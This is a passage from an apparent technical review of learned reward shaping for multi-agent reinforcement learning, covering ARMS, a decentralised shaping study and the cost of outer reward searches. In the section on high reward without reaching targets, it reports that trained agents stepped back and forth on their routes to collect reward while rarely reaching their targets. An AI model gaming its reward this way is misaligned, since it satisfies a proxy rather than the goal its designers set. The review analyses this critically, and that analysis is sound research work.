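for every pair of episodes $\tau$ and $\tau'$ that agent $i$ could bring about, where $R_i(\tau)$ is its return from the episode. If the teammates' policies are fixed and nothing in the environment is random, agent $i$ simply chooses one episode, and the best one is the same under both rewards. Replacing every agent's reward in this way therefore keeps the Nash equilibria.

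The proof depends on the assumption that nothing is random. Suppose a rover can take a safe route for a return of 1, or a risky one that earns 10 with a probability of 20% and otherwise 0. The risky route is better on average, with 2 against 1. Now replace the returns 0, 1 and 10 with 0, 9 and 10. Their order is the same, but the safe route is now better, with 9 against an average of 2. Potential-based shaping doesn't have this problem, because it adds the same amount to every policy's return. The proof also requires teammates to act without randomness, but IPPO and MAPPO, the two learners in the experiments, sample their actions from a probability distribution during training.

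Training ARMS with the loss as printed would raise the learned reward of the segment that earned less, teaching the network the reverse order. The experiments presumably used the correct version, but anyone who implements ARMS should check the sign in the loss.

Abboud and Gal tested ARMS on a pathfinding task with 8, 16 or 32 agents on a 20×20 grid. Each agent heads for its own target, gets a new one on arrival, and must avoid the other agents. It can see a planned route and receives a reward of 0.01 for each point on the route that it reaches. To make the reward sparse, they delivered the accumulated amount only every 20 steps. Each agent receives its own reward, so these experiments test delayed rewards but not a shared team reward. If ARMS ranked segments by a team reward, all the agents in a segment would get the same ranking, and the network would also have to infer which agents had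 contributed to the reward.

The delay already makes the rankings noisy. The network compares segments of 16 steps, so about one in five contains no reward. A reward that arrives three steps into a segment is mostly for moves made before the segment began. Even so, ARMS collected far more reward than the alternatives. The table shows the total original reward with IPPO, averaged over ten seeds.

| Agents | Payment every | No shaping | Distance potential | ARMS |
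|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20 steps | 1,115 | 1,414 | 2,117 |
| 16 | 20 steps | 1,213 | 1,307 | 2,156 |
| 32 | 20 steps | 1,023 | 1,077 | 2,072 |
| 16 | 10 steps | 1,619 | 1,601 | 2,249 |
| 16 | 30 steps | 763 | 905 | 1,800 |

ARMS had no advantage when rewards were immediate. The potential in the fourth column used straight grid distance on a map where 30% of the cells were obstacles, so a potential based on the planned route might have been a stronger baseline.

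### High reward without reaching the targets

The totals in that table don't show that the trained agents hardly ever reached their targets. The agents had learned to step back and forth on their routes, collecting the small reward about half the time. With 16 agents, the IPPO team reached about one target in every two episodes of 256 steps.

Abboud and Gal trace this to a feedback loop. Early in training, agents block one another and see only a narrow range of situations. The reward network learns from those situations, the agents adapt to its rewards, and the next batch of data is even narrower. Raising the bonus for random actions from 0.023 to 0.35 helped. The 16-agent team then reached about 8 targets per episode, and the 32-agent team reached about 30, or roughly one per agent. With 8 agents and MAPPO, the team still reached only about one target per episode.

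More exploration addresses the symptom but not the underlying fault, which is that the original reward gives agents reward for stepping back and forth. Any method that preserves a reward's ordering also keeps the errors in that ordering. The number of targets reached would have been a better outer score, because it would have exposed the failure in the first experiment.

On 50 new maps, agents trained with more exploration also collided less. With 32 agents, they had 4.3 collisions per step, compared with 7.8 without shaping and 6.6 with the potential. The reported target counts cover only ARMS, so we can't tell from them whether it completes the task more often than the other two. Abboud and Gal cite a 2025 method by Bui and colleagues that learns from preferences between whole episodes based on their outcomes. That method is closer to the problem of a single team reward.

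### A negative result for fully decentralised shaping

Akella (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping*, argues that learned rewards can't make up for a lack of central training. In the study, each agent trained its own reward network on local information, with no shared critic. Three agents had to cover three landmarks without colliding, in episodes of 25 steps. The table shows the results over three seeds.

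| Method | Final reward | Landmarks covered, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 1.92 ± 0.87 | 0.27 |
| IPPO | −23.19 ± 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Learned individual shaping | −24.20 ± 0.09 | 0.89 |

Judging by the reported rewards, learned shaping added nothing to IPPO, and both scored far below MAPPO. But MAPPO's agents covered the fewest landmarks, although the reward rises as agents get closer to landmarks. Akella attributes this to MAPPO's agents positioning themselves cleverly. The basic task reward consists of negative distances and collision penalties, so it can't be above zero. MAPPO's positive score must therefore include the bonuses that the study added for covering and approaching landmarks, yet its agents covered hardly any. They could have hovered close to landmarks without covering them, but a scoring error would also explain the numbers.

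The statistics are also inconsistent. The study reports an effect size of 2.84 standard deviations for the gap between MAPPO and learned shaping, but the means and standard deviations in its table give about 42. According to the text, learned shaping's coverage is 7.5% higher than IPPO's, but in the table it is 7.5% lower.

Even with clean numbers, we could learn little about outer searches from this experiment. The policy and the reward network train together, and the study describes no separate team score for evaluating the learned reward. If both maximise the same sum, the network can raise it by giving larger rewards. A fair test would compare learned shaping with and without a central critic, on more than one task. For now, the experiment is weak evidence against decentralised shaping.

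### The cost of judging a reward

An outer search has to train agents before it can tell whether a reward is good. How much training that takes varies enormously:

| Method | What it adjusts | Training before each change | What judges the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture the Flag population | 13 event weights | At least 1,000 games | Match results |
| Football population | 4 reward weights | At least 400 million frames | Match results |
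| LIIR | A learned reward for each agent | One policy update | Estimated team return |
| Language-model search | A whole program | 21 iterations from scratch | Return from deliveries |
| ARMS | One shared reward network | One learning phase | Each agent's own delayed reward |

If one training run for a rover team takes 2 million steps, as MERL's did with a coupling requirement of three, testing eight reward programs with five seeds each would take 40 runs, or 80 million steps. That may be worthwhile if the winning reward works on many maps, but the search would then have to include tests on many maps.

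Shorter runs save computation but favour rewards that give a fast start. A dense reward often speeds up early learning but limits the team's later performance, so the best program after 21 iterations may not be the best after 200. Population-based training avoids starting over, since agents keep what they have learned when their reward weights change. But it still favours short-term gains, as Jaderberg and colleagues acknowledge, because an agent with a promising new reward can be replaced before the reward improves its performance.

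The outer search also needs scores that differ between candidates, and a tightly coupled task may not provide them. Matches between learning teams nearly always give the search something to compare, but a rover team has no opponent. If seven rovers can drive but each picks one of four points at random, they all meet at the same point only about once in 4,000 episodes. If the search tests eight such teams for 100 episodes each, there is an 82% chance that every team scores zero, which makes the choice between their rewards arbitrary.

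Three rovers would meet once in 16 episodes, so the same test would record about six successes per team. An outer search can therefore work when the inner rewards already bring the team close enough to succeed occasionally. Otherwise the designer needs a more graded outer score, such as the largest number of rovers at any one point, but that score is itself a proxy and could favour the wrong teams.
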